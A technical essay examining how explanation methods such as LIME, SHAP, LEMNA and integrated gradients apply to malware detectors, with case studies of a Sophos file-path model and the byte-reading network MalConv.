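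Kernel SHAP gives a copy with only one feature on the same weight as a copy with only one feature off, even though the first has almost nothing in common with the file, so its weights don't measure closeness. It therefore explains the full difference between the classifier's scores for the file and for a baseline, whereas LIME is supposed to describe how the classifier behaves on inputs close to the file. The two can disagree without either being wrong, although people often present them as interchangeable.

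The argument for Shapley values is that they are the only additive attributions with three properties. They add up to the score, features that are missing from the file get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these properties. But the proof assumes that "missing" already has a definition. Suppose we keep the same detector, app and method but change the baseline to a harmless alarm clock app, which starts itself after a reboot but can't send texts. BOOT is then on in both apps and explains none of the difference in their scores, so SMS gets 0.8 and BOOT gets 0.

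Exact Shapley values require $2^M$ queries for $M$ features, so kernel SHAP queries only a sample of the perturbed copies of the input, but it can still be slow. In *XAI and Android Malware Models*, Kulkarni and Stamp (2024) used LIME and kernel SHAP on classifiers of Android malware families. Kernel SHAP took about an hour even after they cut the number of features from 468 to 10. Their LIME runs took around 30 seconds, but each explained a single app, so the times aren't directly comparable.

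### LEMNA

LIME assumes that the detector is roughly linear near the file and that features act independently. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued that security data often violate both assumptions, so they designed *LEMNA* specifically for security software.

For the curvature, LEMNA replaces the single linear model with a mixture of $K$ linear models:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k).$$

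Here $K$ is the number of linear models (in LIME, it is the length of the explanation), $\pi_k$ is the share of model $k$ in the mixture, and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. LEMNA assigns each altered copy to the linear model that fits it best, refits each model to the copies assigned to it, and repeats until the models stop changing. It then picks the linear model that best approximates the detector around the file and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

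For features that depend on their neighbours, LEMNA adds a constraint known as fused lasso:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S.$$

With a small $S$, neighbouring features must have similar coefficients, so they enter the explanation as a group. This suits machine code, where an instruction may take up several bytes and a single byte means little. But it can also blur the explanation. When Warnecke and colleagues explained the same piece of source code with several methods, only LEMNA's explanation was blurred, with relevance spread over too many tokens.

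Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a network that finds the starts of functions in machine code and on a malware classifier for PDF files. The malware classifier had learned from about 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign documents, each described by 135 on/off features, and was right 98.6% of the time. For every test file, the researchers compared the classifier's score with the score the surrogate predicted. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.118 for LIME, about 4.5 times LEMNA's 0.026. On the function finder, LIME's error was roughly 8 to 17 times LEMNA's.

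The fused lasso had little to do with the gain on PDF malware, which presumably came from the mixture. Neighbouring entries in a list of PDF features have no particular connection, so Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 10,000 for the PDF classifier, which is so loose that it hardly constrains anything. For machine code they set it to 0.0001.

A small error at the file itself is also weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. In the toy example, the narrow kernel and kernel SHAP both reproduce the score of 0.9 exactly, yet they give BOOT weights of 0.6 and 0.3, respectively. A mixture of linear models has the same problem. One of its models could exactly fit the app, the app without BOOT, and the app without either feature, while another model fits the remaining case. The first model then gives SMS 0.2 and BOOT 0.6. With a different choice of three cases, it gives SMS 0.8 and BOOT 0, and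 the mixture has zero error either way.

Guo and colleagues' other tests are more informative because they alter files according to the features that the explanation selected. They removed the selected features from a file, transplanted them into a file of the opposite class, or kept them and randomised everything else. Transplanting the top five features changed the PDF classifier's verdict in 75% of cases. LEMNA beat LIME in all three tests. On PDF malware, LIME did no better than picking features at random, even though it had recovered over 90% of the important words in product reviews. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sparse PDF features, which make the classifier's score jump instead of changing smoothly. The sample size may also have contributed, because they gave LIME only 500 copies per file, the same number as LEMNA and a tenth of what Ribeiro and colleagues used in their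 timing example.

Decision trees can also replace LIME's linear model. A tree that checks whether SMS is on and then whether BOOT is on reproduces the toy detector exactly and makes the combination visible. PaTEx, described in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), groups malware samples into regions and fits one small tree per region. Its reported fidelity is higher than that of LIME and SHAP on two Windows datasets and one Android dataset. Because each tree explains a whole group of files, it gives less detail about any single file.

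### Programs that cannot exist

All of these methods need the detector to score copies of a sample with some features missing, but most detectors have no way to represent a missing feature. Warnecke and colleagues set the missing features to zero when they applied LIME and SHAP to malware detectors. This is fairly natural for an Android app described by strings, because zero already means that the string is absent, but the resulting app may still be strange.

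The vector for an app that sends text messages contains both the permission SEND_SMS and the function call that sends the text. LIME may create a copy that lacks the permission but keeps the call. Android would normally refuse to send the message, and the mismatch can itself hint at an exploit, so the copy isn't simply a more harmless version of the app. The detector's score for it may reflect the mismatch, or may be arbitrary if the training data contained no such apps.

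Windows features depend on each other even more. Setting the entropy to zero in EMBER's vector without changing the byte counts describes a file that nobody could build. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) examine this problem in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Interventional SHAP, a common form of the method, fills in missing features with values from other files instead of zeros. They prove that whenever groups of features depend on each other, the resulting mixtures of features follow a different distribution from real programs. They also measure the dependence between feature groups in EMBER, EMBER2024 and a third Windows dataset, and find it strong enough that the mixtures are usually unrealistic.

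An impossible program is still a legitimate input to a mathematical function, so the network's outputs on such programs seem relevant to finding out what it computes. But nothing in training forced those outputs to be sensible, so an analyst may learn little about how the detector treats real files from an attribution built on them.

Conditional SHAP avoids the impossible mixtures by averaging only over files consistent with the features already known, but it can credit features the detector ignores. Suppose a detector uses one measure of entropy, which contributes 0.6 to a file's score. Now add two features that the detector ignores but that carry exactly the same information. Knowing any one of the three is as good as knowing them all, so conditional SHAP gives each 0.2. Mohseni and colleagues prove that when $m$ features carry the same information, each gets $1/m$ of the credit. When they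 added redundant features to EMBER data and kept the detectors fixed, credit moved away from the features in use, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

This makes dataset artifacts harder to find. Packing leaves traces in many features, so a detector's reliance on packing could look minor in each one, while features it never uses look suspicious. Mohseni and colleagues also show that an unused feature's attribution can switch from positive to negative if the dataset changes but the detector stays the same.

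Raw bytes are harder still, because zero is an ordinary byte value, so writing zeros over part of a program doesn't remove it. Instructions on ordinary PCs also vary in length, so changing one byte can change where the next instruction seems to begin.

LIME can also miss a suspicious byte sequence that occurs twice. Deleting only one copy doesn't change MalConv's score, because the other still triggers the same filter just as strongly. Suppose the score is 0.9 if at least one copy is present and 0.1 otherwise. A very narrow kernel gives both copies a coefficient of 0, while weighting all perturbed samples equally gives each copy a coefficient of 0.4. The advice to keep the kernel wide therefore seems sound for a file with a lot of repetition, but a wide kernel also relies more on heavily damaged programs.

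### Choosing the components

LIME can only attribute a prediction to components that someone chose beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The sepia tone isn't confined to any patch, so an explanation made of patches can't describe what the model does. LIME would have the same problem with a malware detector that relies on a file's size or overall entropy.

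| Components | What the explanation can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and other strings | Which declared abilities raised the score | How the app uses them |
| API calls | Which system functions raised the score | The order and number of the calls |
| Sections of a PE file | Which part of the file mattered | Which instructions or data within it |
| Single bytes | Exact positions | Any meaning, without further analysis |
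| Regions of a picture | Which areas of the picture mattered | The file's own boundaries |
| Groups of numerical features | The general kind of evidence | Opposite effects within a group |

If LIME treats each byte of a one-megabyte file as a separate feature, five thousand altered copies give it only five thousand equations for a million unknown weights, so there is no unique answer without a strong sparsity penalty. Someone therefore has to group the bytes, and LIME can only assign weights to those groups. If each group is a whole section of the file, LIME can find that the code section mattered, but it can't tell whether the classifier responded to a routine that encrypts files or to a pattern the compiler produces.

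LIME's explanations are easier to read when the features are API calls. Maniriho, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2022) built *MalDetConv*, a dynamic detector that reads a Windows program's sequence of calls, and applied LIME to it, treating each call as a word. For one malicious file, the calls that counted most towards the verdict included CreateToolhelp32Snapshot, Process32FirstW, Process32NextW and NtOpenProcess. These calls list the running programs and open one of them, as malware does when it looks for a process to inject code into. An analyst would naturally take the explanation to describe this behaviour.

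But the story depends on the order of the calls, and LIME's text version never tests order because it deletes every occurrence of a word at once. MalDetConv's network does read sequences, so it may have learned the whole routine, or only that these names are common in malware. The explanation would look much the same in both cases. For a benign file, one of the most influential calls was IsDebuggerPresent, which malware often uses to check whether an analyst is watching. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had learned what the calls are for.

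When malware is shown as a picture, LIME's components are usually patches of similar pixels. *To believe or not to believe* (2019) extended LIME this way to pictures of a program's recorded behaviour and checked the results against security knowledge. The check is necessary because a highlighted patch can't be interpreted until someone translates it back into the events it represents.

Some researchers merge features after computing the attributions. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) reduces 2,381 SHAP values for an EMBER detector to nine groups and passes the five largest to a language model that writes an explanation in plain English. Grouping makes the attributions much easier to read, but it loses detail. If one header field adds 0.3 to the score and another subtracts 0.3, they sum to zero and the header appears not to matter. A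 broad group like "header information" can also hide a single suspicious field, such as a compiler version that happens to separate malware from benign files.

Permissions avoid many of these difficulties because each one has a name and a documented purpose, but Kulkarni and Stamp's explanations are still hard to interpret. In one of them, SEND_SMS pointed strongly and correctly towards ransomware. For an app from a different family, the same permission pointed towards both ransomware and a banking trojan, and both were wrong. The permission was readable in each case, but readers couldn't tell from its name what the classifier had combined it with.

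File paths are among the more convenient inputs for LIME because they split into folder names and words that an analyst can recognise, and removing a word usually still leaves a possible path.

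## What did LIME find in a commercial detector that reads file paths?

In 2019, Kyadige and colleagues at the security company Sophos described a neural detector that reads a program's file path on a customer's computer as well as its contents. Adding the path improved detection considerably. LIME showed that some of the improvement came from files named after their hashes, which customers had used to test the product. The researchers removed these files from their test data. They concluded that the network had also learned something real about paths, but that is harder to establish.

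### The detector and its data

A path lists the folders that lead to a file, followed by the file's name, as in `C:\users\Bob\appdata\local\temp\rar\payment.scr`. Moving a program doesn't change its code, but attackers have reasons for choosing a particular path. An obscure folder keeps the program out of sight, a random name helps it avoid simple disk scans, and a name like "payment" tempts people to open it. Because some paths contribute to the harm, the causal test doesn't rule out paths as clearly as it rules out packing.

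The company's products had recorded the path and hash of each program on customers' machines but, for privacy and bandwidth reasons, not the program itself. Kyadige and colleagues looked up the hashes at services that collect files for security companies and downloaded the programs they could find. They replaced drive letters and user names with placeholders, and kept at most five paths per program so that very common paths wouldn't dominate. The training set held 9.1 million files that first appeared between June and mid-November 2018, about 693,000 of them malicious. The test files first appeared in January 2019, and no program was in both sets.

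The network has two branches. One takes 1,024 numbers computed from the program's contents, which describe its headers, imports, text strings, and how random its bytes look. The other takes the last 100 characters of the file path. A version with 300 characters did slightly better but took much longer to train. Filters scan the path in windows of two to five characters, and the network adds up each filter's responses over the whole path, whereas MalConv keeps only the strongest response. Later layers combine the two branches into a single score.

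For comparison, the team trained one network on contents alone and another on paths alone. They included the path-only network to check whether the path by itself accounted for the improvement. They trained each of the three networks five times from different random starting weights and reported average detection rates.

### LIME with one change at a time

Kyadige and colleagues explained a verdict by altering the program's path while leaving its contents unchanged. They split the path into tokens at slashes, dots and similar separators, which gives nine tokens for the payment example. Then they made 5,000 copies of the path and changed one randomly chosen token in each, deleting it half the time and replacing it with a random string the other half.

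Standard LIME often switches off many components in the same copy and gives more weight to copies near the original. The Sophos version treats all paths with one changed token as about equally far from the original, so it has no distance kernel. It gives the original path as much weight as all 5,000 copies together so that the surrogate, a lasso regression, reproduces the original's score.

With only one change per copy, the regression reduces to something simple. The linear model has enough freedom to match both the original score and the average score for each changed token, so the heavy weight on the original makes little difference. Apart from a small reduction by the lasso penalty, the weight of a token $t$ in the path $x$ is

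$$\phi_t \approx f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(x \text{ without } t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \bar{f}(x \text{ with } t \text{ replaced}),$$

where $f$ is the network's output before the final step that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over the random replacements. Deleting a given token always produces the same path, so about half of the 5,000 copies repeat the same nine deletions.

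The random strings are also features in the regression, but they hardly matter. The team used scikit-learn's Lasso, which averages the squared error over all copies, according to the documentation page *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*. With the study's penalty of 0.01, a string that occurs in one of 5,000 copies gets no weight unless it shifts the output by more than 50.

This version, like the narrow kernel in the toy Android detector, measures the effect of changing one thing at a time, so it gives little weight to two clues when either alone would be enough.

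The random replacements can also distort the weights. Suppose a network adds 4 to its output for every random-looking name in the path and ignores everything else. Deleting an ordinary folder name such as "editor" changes nothing, but replacing it with a random string raises the output by 4. The formula therefore gives "editor" a weight of −2, so the word looks like a sign of a harmless program even though the network ignores it. A random name gets only +2, because deleting it lowers the output by 4 but replacing it with another random name changes nothing.

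### Files named after their own hashes

Kyadige and colleagues also used LIME to find which tokens mattered most across many files. They ran it on 200 test files and averaged the weights of each token. They chose the 100 malicious files whose scores rose most when the network was given the path, and the 100 benign files whose scores fell most. Before comparing scores, they calibrated the networks on separate files, because two networks may use the range from 0 to 1 differently.

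In the first analysis, the ten tokens that most raised the scores of malicious files all contained hexadecimal digests, which are hashes written in digits and the letters a to f. Their weights ranged from 13.3 to 26.1. The output $f$ is on a log-odds scale, so a weight of 26.1 multiplies the odds of "malicious" by more than 200 billion, which no file name could justify.

The team traced these tokens to tests run by customers, some of whom may have been other security organisations. The file names in those tests were SHA-256 hashes, which are 64 hexadecimal characters long. The network also responded strongly to words such as "malware" and "prevalent" in the paths. The researchers consider this a poor way to test a product, since a network like theirs could do well just by reading the file names.

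The network had apparently learned to treat a long run of hexadecimal characters as a sign of malware. It can't simply have memorised the names, because each program has its own hash and none of the test programs were in the training set. Adding up the filter responses may have made the pattern easier to learn, because a 64-character hash contains dozens of windows with the same kind of characters. The pattern carried over to new files, but it reflected how customers test antivirus software.

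Ribeiro and colleagues had discussed a similar leak in medical data, where patients' ID numbers correlated with the label a model had to predict. They argued that such a leak is very hard to spot in predictions and raw data but much easier in an explanation, because the ID appears among the reasons. The hash names appeared in the Sophos list in the same way.

### How much the artifact was worth

Kyadige and colleagues removed every test file whose path contained "malware", "prevalent", the company's name, or a string of at least ten hexadecimal characters. This took out 25,591 of 275,374 files, or about 9%. Then they measured detection again:

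| False positive rate and test set | Content only | Path only | Content and path | Reduction in missed malware from adding paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, all files | 57.0% | 60.9% | 74.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1%, after pruning | 54.7% | 52.2% | 69.3% | 32.3% |
| 0.01%, all files | 30.4% | 36.5% | 62.6% | 46.3% |
| 0.01%, after pruning | 33.9% | 23.3% | 55.8% | 33.1% |

The last column compares the combined network with the content-only network. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the content-only network would miss 430 of every 1,000 malicious files in the full test set, and the combined network would miss 251. In the pruned set, the content-only network would miss 453 and the combined network would miss 307.

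On the full test set, the path-only network caught more malware than the content-only network at both thresholds, but it fell behind once the customers' tests were removed. The content-only network also did slightly worse at the 0.1% threshold after the removal, so the removed files were probably a bit easier than average to recognise from their contents too.

The combined network kept most of its lead over the content-only network. At 0.1%, the lead shrank from 17.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so about four fifths remained. At 0.01%, about two thirds remained, though the content-only network's results varied a lot between training runs at that threshold.

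The team also counted how many verdicts on malicious files changed when the network could see paths, and the result at 0.1% is hard to reconcile with this table. The combined network caught 3,601 files that the content-only network missed, and missed 1,799 that the content-only network caught. The net gain of 1,802 files is about 4.6% of the malicious files in the pruned test set, but the averages imply 14.6%. Random variation between training runs was under one percentage point, so it can't explain the gap. At 0.01%, both calculations give a gain of about 22 points.

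Perasso and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the earlier studies they discussed hadn't tried to quantify how much Windows detectors rely on spurious correlations. The Sophos figures are a partial exception. They measure how much an artifact inflated a test result, but a network can keep relying on an artifact that no longer improves its test results.

That is probably what happened here, because Kyadige and colleagues describe removing the files only from the test set. If the training files kept their hash names, the network still treats such names as strong evidence of malware. A harmless program stored under its hash would then be more likely to set off a false alarm. Retraining the network with those files removed would have shown whether it could find at least as much malware without this shortcut.

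Artifacts from testing malware can reduce detection much more than this. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied dynamic detectors, which classify programs by their behaviour. Researchers usually record that behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Detectors trained and tested on sandbox recordings caught about 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. On recordings from real customers' machines, the same methods caught about 17%. Training on customers' recordings raised this to about 49%.

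One cause was that a lot of malware stops early when it detects a sandbox. The detectors learned that very short recordings mean malware, but this correlation is absent on customers' machines, where the malware has no reason to stop. Another cause was testing on the harder files that remain after signatures and static detectors have dealt with the easy ones. Kaya and colleagues estimate that this alone lowers detection from 95% to about 60%.

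The Sophos network was at least trained on data from the kind of machines it was meant to protect. Hash-based file names were a real pattern on those machines, so the later-dated test set didn't reveal the network's reliance on them.

### Had the network learned anything about malware?

After pruning, Kyadige and colleagues chose 200 files again by the same rule and repeated the analysis. Some of the strongest tokens were:

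| Files and effect | Tokens and average weights |
|---|---|
| Malicious, raised the score | 2786 (7.4), 4327 (5.9), 8o0sdtwhrxkz (4.2), setup (3.3) |
| Malicious, lowered the score | onv2k (−6.7), computerz (−6.4), westlake (−5.6), editor (−5.1) |
| Benign, raised the score | miner (9.4), z (8.2), 2639 (6.9), mineropt (6.5) |
| Benign, lowered the score | msi61f0 (−8.0), part (−7.0), ciscosparklauncher (−6.6), setup (−4.4) |

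They took this as a sign that the network was learning useful context from paths, "not just mere data artifacts".

Some of the individual explanations make sense. In one malicious file's path, LIME highlighted "kmsauto", the name of a legally dubious tool for activating Microsoft products. Microsoft's scanner flags the tool as potentially unwanted. In another path, LIME highlighted "pcrepairkit", which makes sense because supposed repair kits often contain spyware. The high weight of "miner" is also reasonable, even though the files in question were benign, because malware often uses victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

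But "kmsauto" and "pcrepairkit", which the team picked as interesting examples, are the names of particular products. A network could memorize these names like entries on a blacklist without learning anything about illegal activation tools or fake repair software. A simple test would have been to rename a copy of KMSAuto and check whether the network still flagged it.

The network also seems to combine the path with the file's contents. For a harmless program called "task management.exe", the word "management" lowered the score. When the researchers kept the path but swapped in a randomly chosen malicious program, the word affected the score much less. This is decent evidence of an interaction, because the word would have had the same effect both times if the network just added a path score to a content score. But it is only one example, and it doesn't show that the interaction is sensible.

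In another case, malware posed as an unfinished Chrome download. Harmless unfinished downloads have the same kind of name, and the path made practically no difference to detection. If the network had learned to treat the download folder or the random digits in these names as signs of malware, the path would probably have had more effect.

The change of sign for "setup" is weaker evidence than it looks. Kyadige and colleagues attribute it to the word's position in the path, but the malicious and benign files also differed in their contents. The researchers had also chosen malicious files whose paths raised their scores and benign files whose paths lowered them. Even if the effect of "setup" varied haphazardly from file to file, this selection would favour malicious files in which the word raised the score and benign files in which it lowered the score. The two averages show that the word's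 weight isn't constant, but not that it varies for a good reason.

The same selection affects the whole table, which includes only files whose path pushed the network towards the right answer. These 200 files are less than 0.1% of the test set. In a separate analysis of errors, malicious files in the recycle bin or system restore folders sometimes passed as benign, because most files there are harmless and have random names. Malware with words like "payroll" or "time sheet" in its path sometimes passed as benign too. The study describes such failures as uncommon and limited to files that the network couldn't clearly classify from their contents, but an attacker could cause them deliberately by choosing a name.

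Nine of the ten tokens that most raised the scores of malicious files after pruning were numbers or meaningless strings of letters. Kyadige and colleagues suggest that these are "perhaps an attempt at obfuscation". That is plausible for a name like 8o0sdtwhrxkz, but the top two, 2786 and 4327, could just as easily be temporary folders or item numbers in a collection of test files.

Random-looking strings also lowered the scores of malicious files. In the analysis before pruning, they made up at least five of the ten tokens that lowered those scores most, for example welivzoqf3uils. The network may have learned which folders normally contain random names, as the errors in the recycle bin suggest, or it may have been reacting to letter combinations that happened to be more common in one class.

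The LIME runs contained the data to investigate this. If the network reacts to randomness in general, replacing one random name with another should hardly change the score, while deleting the name should change it a lot. If the network reacts to particular letters, replacement and deletion should have similar effects. The published weights average the two kinds of change, so readers can't tell from them which explanation is right.

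The pruned list also contains two ten-digit numbers, 3015798005 and 2198205786. Digits are hexadecimal characters, so the rule as described should have removed both files. Both numbers are too short to be SHA-256 hashes, and the cause may just be an imprecise description of the rule.

File paths helped most clearly with one family of trojans. These files were always named app.exe and stored in a temporary folder with a random nine-digit name. The training set contained about 10,000 of them and the test set 969. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the content-only network caught 152 of the 969 test files, and the combined network caught another 575. Those 575 were roughly a sixth of all the malicious files that only the combined network caught.

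The attackers really did use that path, so the clue isn't an artifact of data collection, and it passes the deployment test for as long as they keep using it. But it describes the habits of one group of attackers, and an analyst could write it as a one-line rule. "Useful context" is a fair name for it. It is much less clear that the network learned the "actual malicious/benign concepts" described in the study's conclusion.

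Sophos' *The File Path Model* (2020), a summary for a wider audience, repeats that conclusion almost word for word but leaves out the customers' tests. Sophos apparently still found LIME useful, since its *Killed By ML* (2021) applies the method to a network that detects malicious web addresses.

Token weights also can't reveal a clue that belongs to the whole path, such as its length. In Sophos' *ML Expectation vs. Reality, Part 1* (2020), Kyadige warns that different products may cut the same text field to different lengths. If most of the malware comes from one product and most of the benign files from another, a model can learn to use the length, which is useless once the detector is deployed. This was less of a risk in the path study because one company's products recorded the paths of both classes.

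### Do paths help a better detector?

A competing explanation of the Sophos results is that file names can predict whether a file is malware without any context from its contents. In *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?*, Nguyen, Raff and Sant-Miller (2019) trained a network on only the names under which people had uploaded the EMBER files to VirusTotal. It reached an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). A network trained on EMBER's features reached 0.99, and adding the names to those features lowered the score to 0.97.

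They concluded that names contain only a noisy copy of information already in the file. Sophos had hashed all header and import information into 256 slots, while EMBER's features keep much more of it separate. On this account, paths helped the Sophos network because they restored information that its features had lost.

That may be part of the explanation, but this experiment alone can't support the whole argument. EMBER is an easy dataset, and a detector that already scores 0.99 has little room to improve. A file name also contains less information than a full path. A network should be able to ignore a useless input, so the drop to 0.97 may come from a problem with training. The name branch had learned from the same files as the combined network, so its output probably looked more reliable on those files than it was on new ones.

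Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same kind of artifact as Sophos. Some people had added words for malware to the names of the files they uploaded, which made those files trivial to classify. The researchers dropped every name containing "vir", "mal" or "hack" from the training files as well as the test files. The rule is crude (it would also drop "virtualbox" and "normal"), but it kept the network from learning the artifact. They also checked for memorisation, which the Sophos study did not. A lookup table of names from the training set detected only 23% of the test malware, so most of the name network's success came from names it hadn't seen before.

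*Quo Vadis* (Trizna, 2022) tested file paths together with EMBER's richer features. The paths came from another security company's customers, and the path network closely followed the Sophos design. On files collected three months after the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a network using EMBER's features caught 56.9% of the malware and the path network caught 33.3%. A third network, which read the system calls each program made in an emulator, caught 33.9%. All three together caught 86.3%. Adding only the paths to EMBER's features also improved detection.

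This improvement counts against the idea that paths merely make up for poor content features. The test set had only 10,000 benign files, so the threshold allowed only ten false alarms and the exact percentages are imprecise, but the improvement is too large to come from that alone. Trizna did not explain individual verdicts or describe looking for customers' tests, so some of the improvement could come from malware that customers had downloaded on purpose, as it did at Sophos before the pruning.

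## Which parts of a Windows program do byte-reading networks rely on?

LIME handles file paths well because they have few parts, but a network like MalConv reads far too many bytes for LIME to switch off one at a time. Researchers with access to the network can instead use its gradients, which give an attribution for every byte at once, and then add up the attributions for each part of the file. The studies all found that these networks respond to headers and unused space as well as to compiled code, but their results differ on how much, partly because they measured it differently.

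### What MalConv can respond to

MalConv reads a file in consecutive, non-overlapping 500-byte windows. Each of its 128 filters passes on only its strongest response, so a file's score comes from at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, which is about 6% of a one-megabyte input.

This design probably favours the header. Each filter has separate weights for the 500 positions in its window. Every file starts at the beginning of the first window, so header fields appear at nearly the same positions across files, whereas a routine in the code can start anywhere in a window.

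Raff and colleagues checked where the network's strongest responses fell in 224 randomly chosen programs. The PE header held about 61% of the windows that counted towards "malicious" and 58% of those that counted towards "benign". Sections of compiled code held about 13% and 15%. The team saw this as an improvement because earlier models built on short byte sequences had taken almost all their information from the header, while this network also used other parts of the file.

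These figures are counts of windows and don't reflect how strongly each one affected the score. The two tallies add up to 45,522 windows, but 128 filters can mark at most 28,672 windows in 224 files. Many windows must therefore appear more than once, perhaps because they counted towards both verdicts. The team found the packed section UPX1 in both tallies and suggested that MalConv may have avoided equating packing with malware, but this finding offers little support for that idea if the same windows were counted in both.

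### Integrated gradients

The plain gradient fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output it alone produced. The gradient has the same problem when a detector is already nearly certain about a file.

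Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that is supposed to contain no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. The attributions must add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the sum is clearly off, the user needs more points.

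The toy Android detector from the LIME section shows the difference. Its score is $0.1 + 0.2 \cdot \text{SMS} + 0.6 \cdot \text{SMS} \cdot \text{BOOT}$, and the app has both features. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, the plain gradient gives SMS $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$ and BOOT 0.6, the same as LIME with a narrow kernel. Integrated gradients starts with everything off, so both features equal $\alpha$ along the line:

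$$\text{SMS: } \int_0^1 (0.2 + 0.6\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \text{BOOT: } \int_0^1 0.6\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.3.$$

The two attributions add up to 0.8, which is the app's score of 0.9 minus the baseline's 0.1.

They are also the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always give the same result. Suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is all zeros, and the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns it all the credit, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

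The straight line is also a choice, because switching on SMS and BOOT one after the other satisfies completeness too. The attributions then depend on the order, as they did in the Shapley calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, which is a good reason to use it. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, points out that each such proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

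### What is an absent byte?

Moving gradually from one byte value to another makes little sense. In machine code for ordinary PCs, byte 80 is the instruction `push eax` and byte 84 is `push esp`. The value halfway between them, 82, is `push edx`, which isn't a mixture of the two.

MalConv represents each byte value as a list of eight learned numbers, so researchers can avoid this problem by drawing the straight line between those lists. The line then no longer passes through unrelated instructions. Its intermediate points still don't correspond to any possible file, though, so nothing like them appeared in the network's training data.

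The method then needs a baseline, which for pictures is often a black image. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues considered two baselines for programs, an empty file and a file whose bytes are all zero. MalConv fills unused input with a special padding value, 256, which no real byte can have, so an empty file consists entirely of padding. The network's malware score was practically zero for the empty file but 20% for the file of zeros, so they chose the empty file.

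Using an empty file as the baseline is sensible, but it affects what the attributions mean. Suppose every program contains the same line of text in its DOS stub, and a detector's score rises when that text is present. The empty file lacks the text, so the text gets a positive attribution in every program, even though it can't help the detector tell malicious programs from harmless ones.

Attributions for unused space depend even more on the baseline. Build tools usually fill the gaps between sections with zeros. If the baseline is a file of zeros, then $x_i - x'_i = 0$ for each of these bytes, and their attribution is zero whatever the network has learned. With an empty-file baseline, the same bytes can get large attributions.

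### Headers, or features an analyst would recognise?

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a copy of MalConv trained on EMBER. In a malicious program, they found attributions scattered over the DOS header, although Windows ignores most of that header. The code section had a large effect, but the PE and optional headers together had a larger one. They concluded that MalConv had learned correlations that have little to do with whether a program is malicious, possibly because of its training data.

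Their case is stronger for the PE and optional headers than for the DOS header. They argue that most of the DOS header should be irrelevant because it is the same in every Windows program. But bytes that never vary also can't be a shortcut for telling malicious programs from benign ones, and they may still get an attribution when the baseline is an empty file. The other headers vary, for example in their timestamps and linker versions. The evidence is also mainly a breakdown of one malicious program, so it doesn't show how typical the pattern is.

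Bose, Barao and Liu (2020) examined MalConv's filters in *Explaining AI for Malware Detection*. They moved gradually between correctly classified files to find where the classification changed, and checked which filters tended to respond together. They describe one filter as specialising in malicious traits and another as generalising across samples. These findings help explain how the filters' roles differ, but provide much less information about which properties of a program they detect.

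*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) came closer to answering this question. Coull and Gardner, of the security company FireEye, studied a deeper network, with five filter layers, that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file. They matched the network's responses to the disassembled program to find out what an analyst would see at the places where the network responded.

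The filters in the first layer scanned only eleven bytes at a time. Some responded to the names of imported functions, such as those Windows provides for encrypting data. Others responded to short runs of instructions, such as several pushes followed by a call, which is how a program passes arguments to a function.

To explain whole verdicts, Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, which resembles integrated gradients but averages over many baselines drawn from real programs. They applied it to six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware attacks. The network had picked up several features that security experts also build by hand:

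- a checksum of zero in the header, which counted towards "malicious" (many malicious programs have a wrong checksum)
- the absence of the directory entry that signed programs have
- the names of certain imported functions
- the import and export tables of a second program hidden inside the first

The strongest sign of a benign file was often the Rich header, which only Microsoft's linker adds. Its contents are scrambled, so the network could hardly have learned anything from them. Coull and Gardner think the network instead used the text that follows the header to detect whether the header was there, and so could tell whether the developer had used Microsoft's tools. A fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi.

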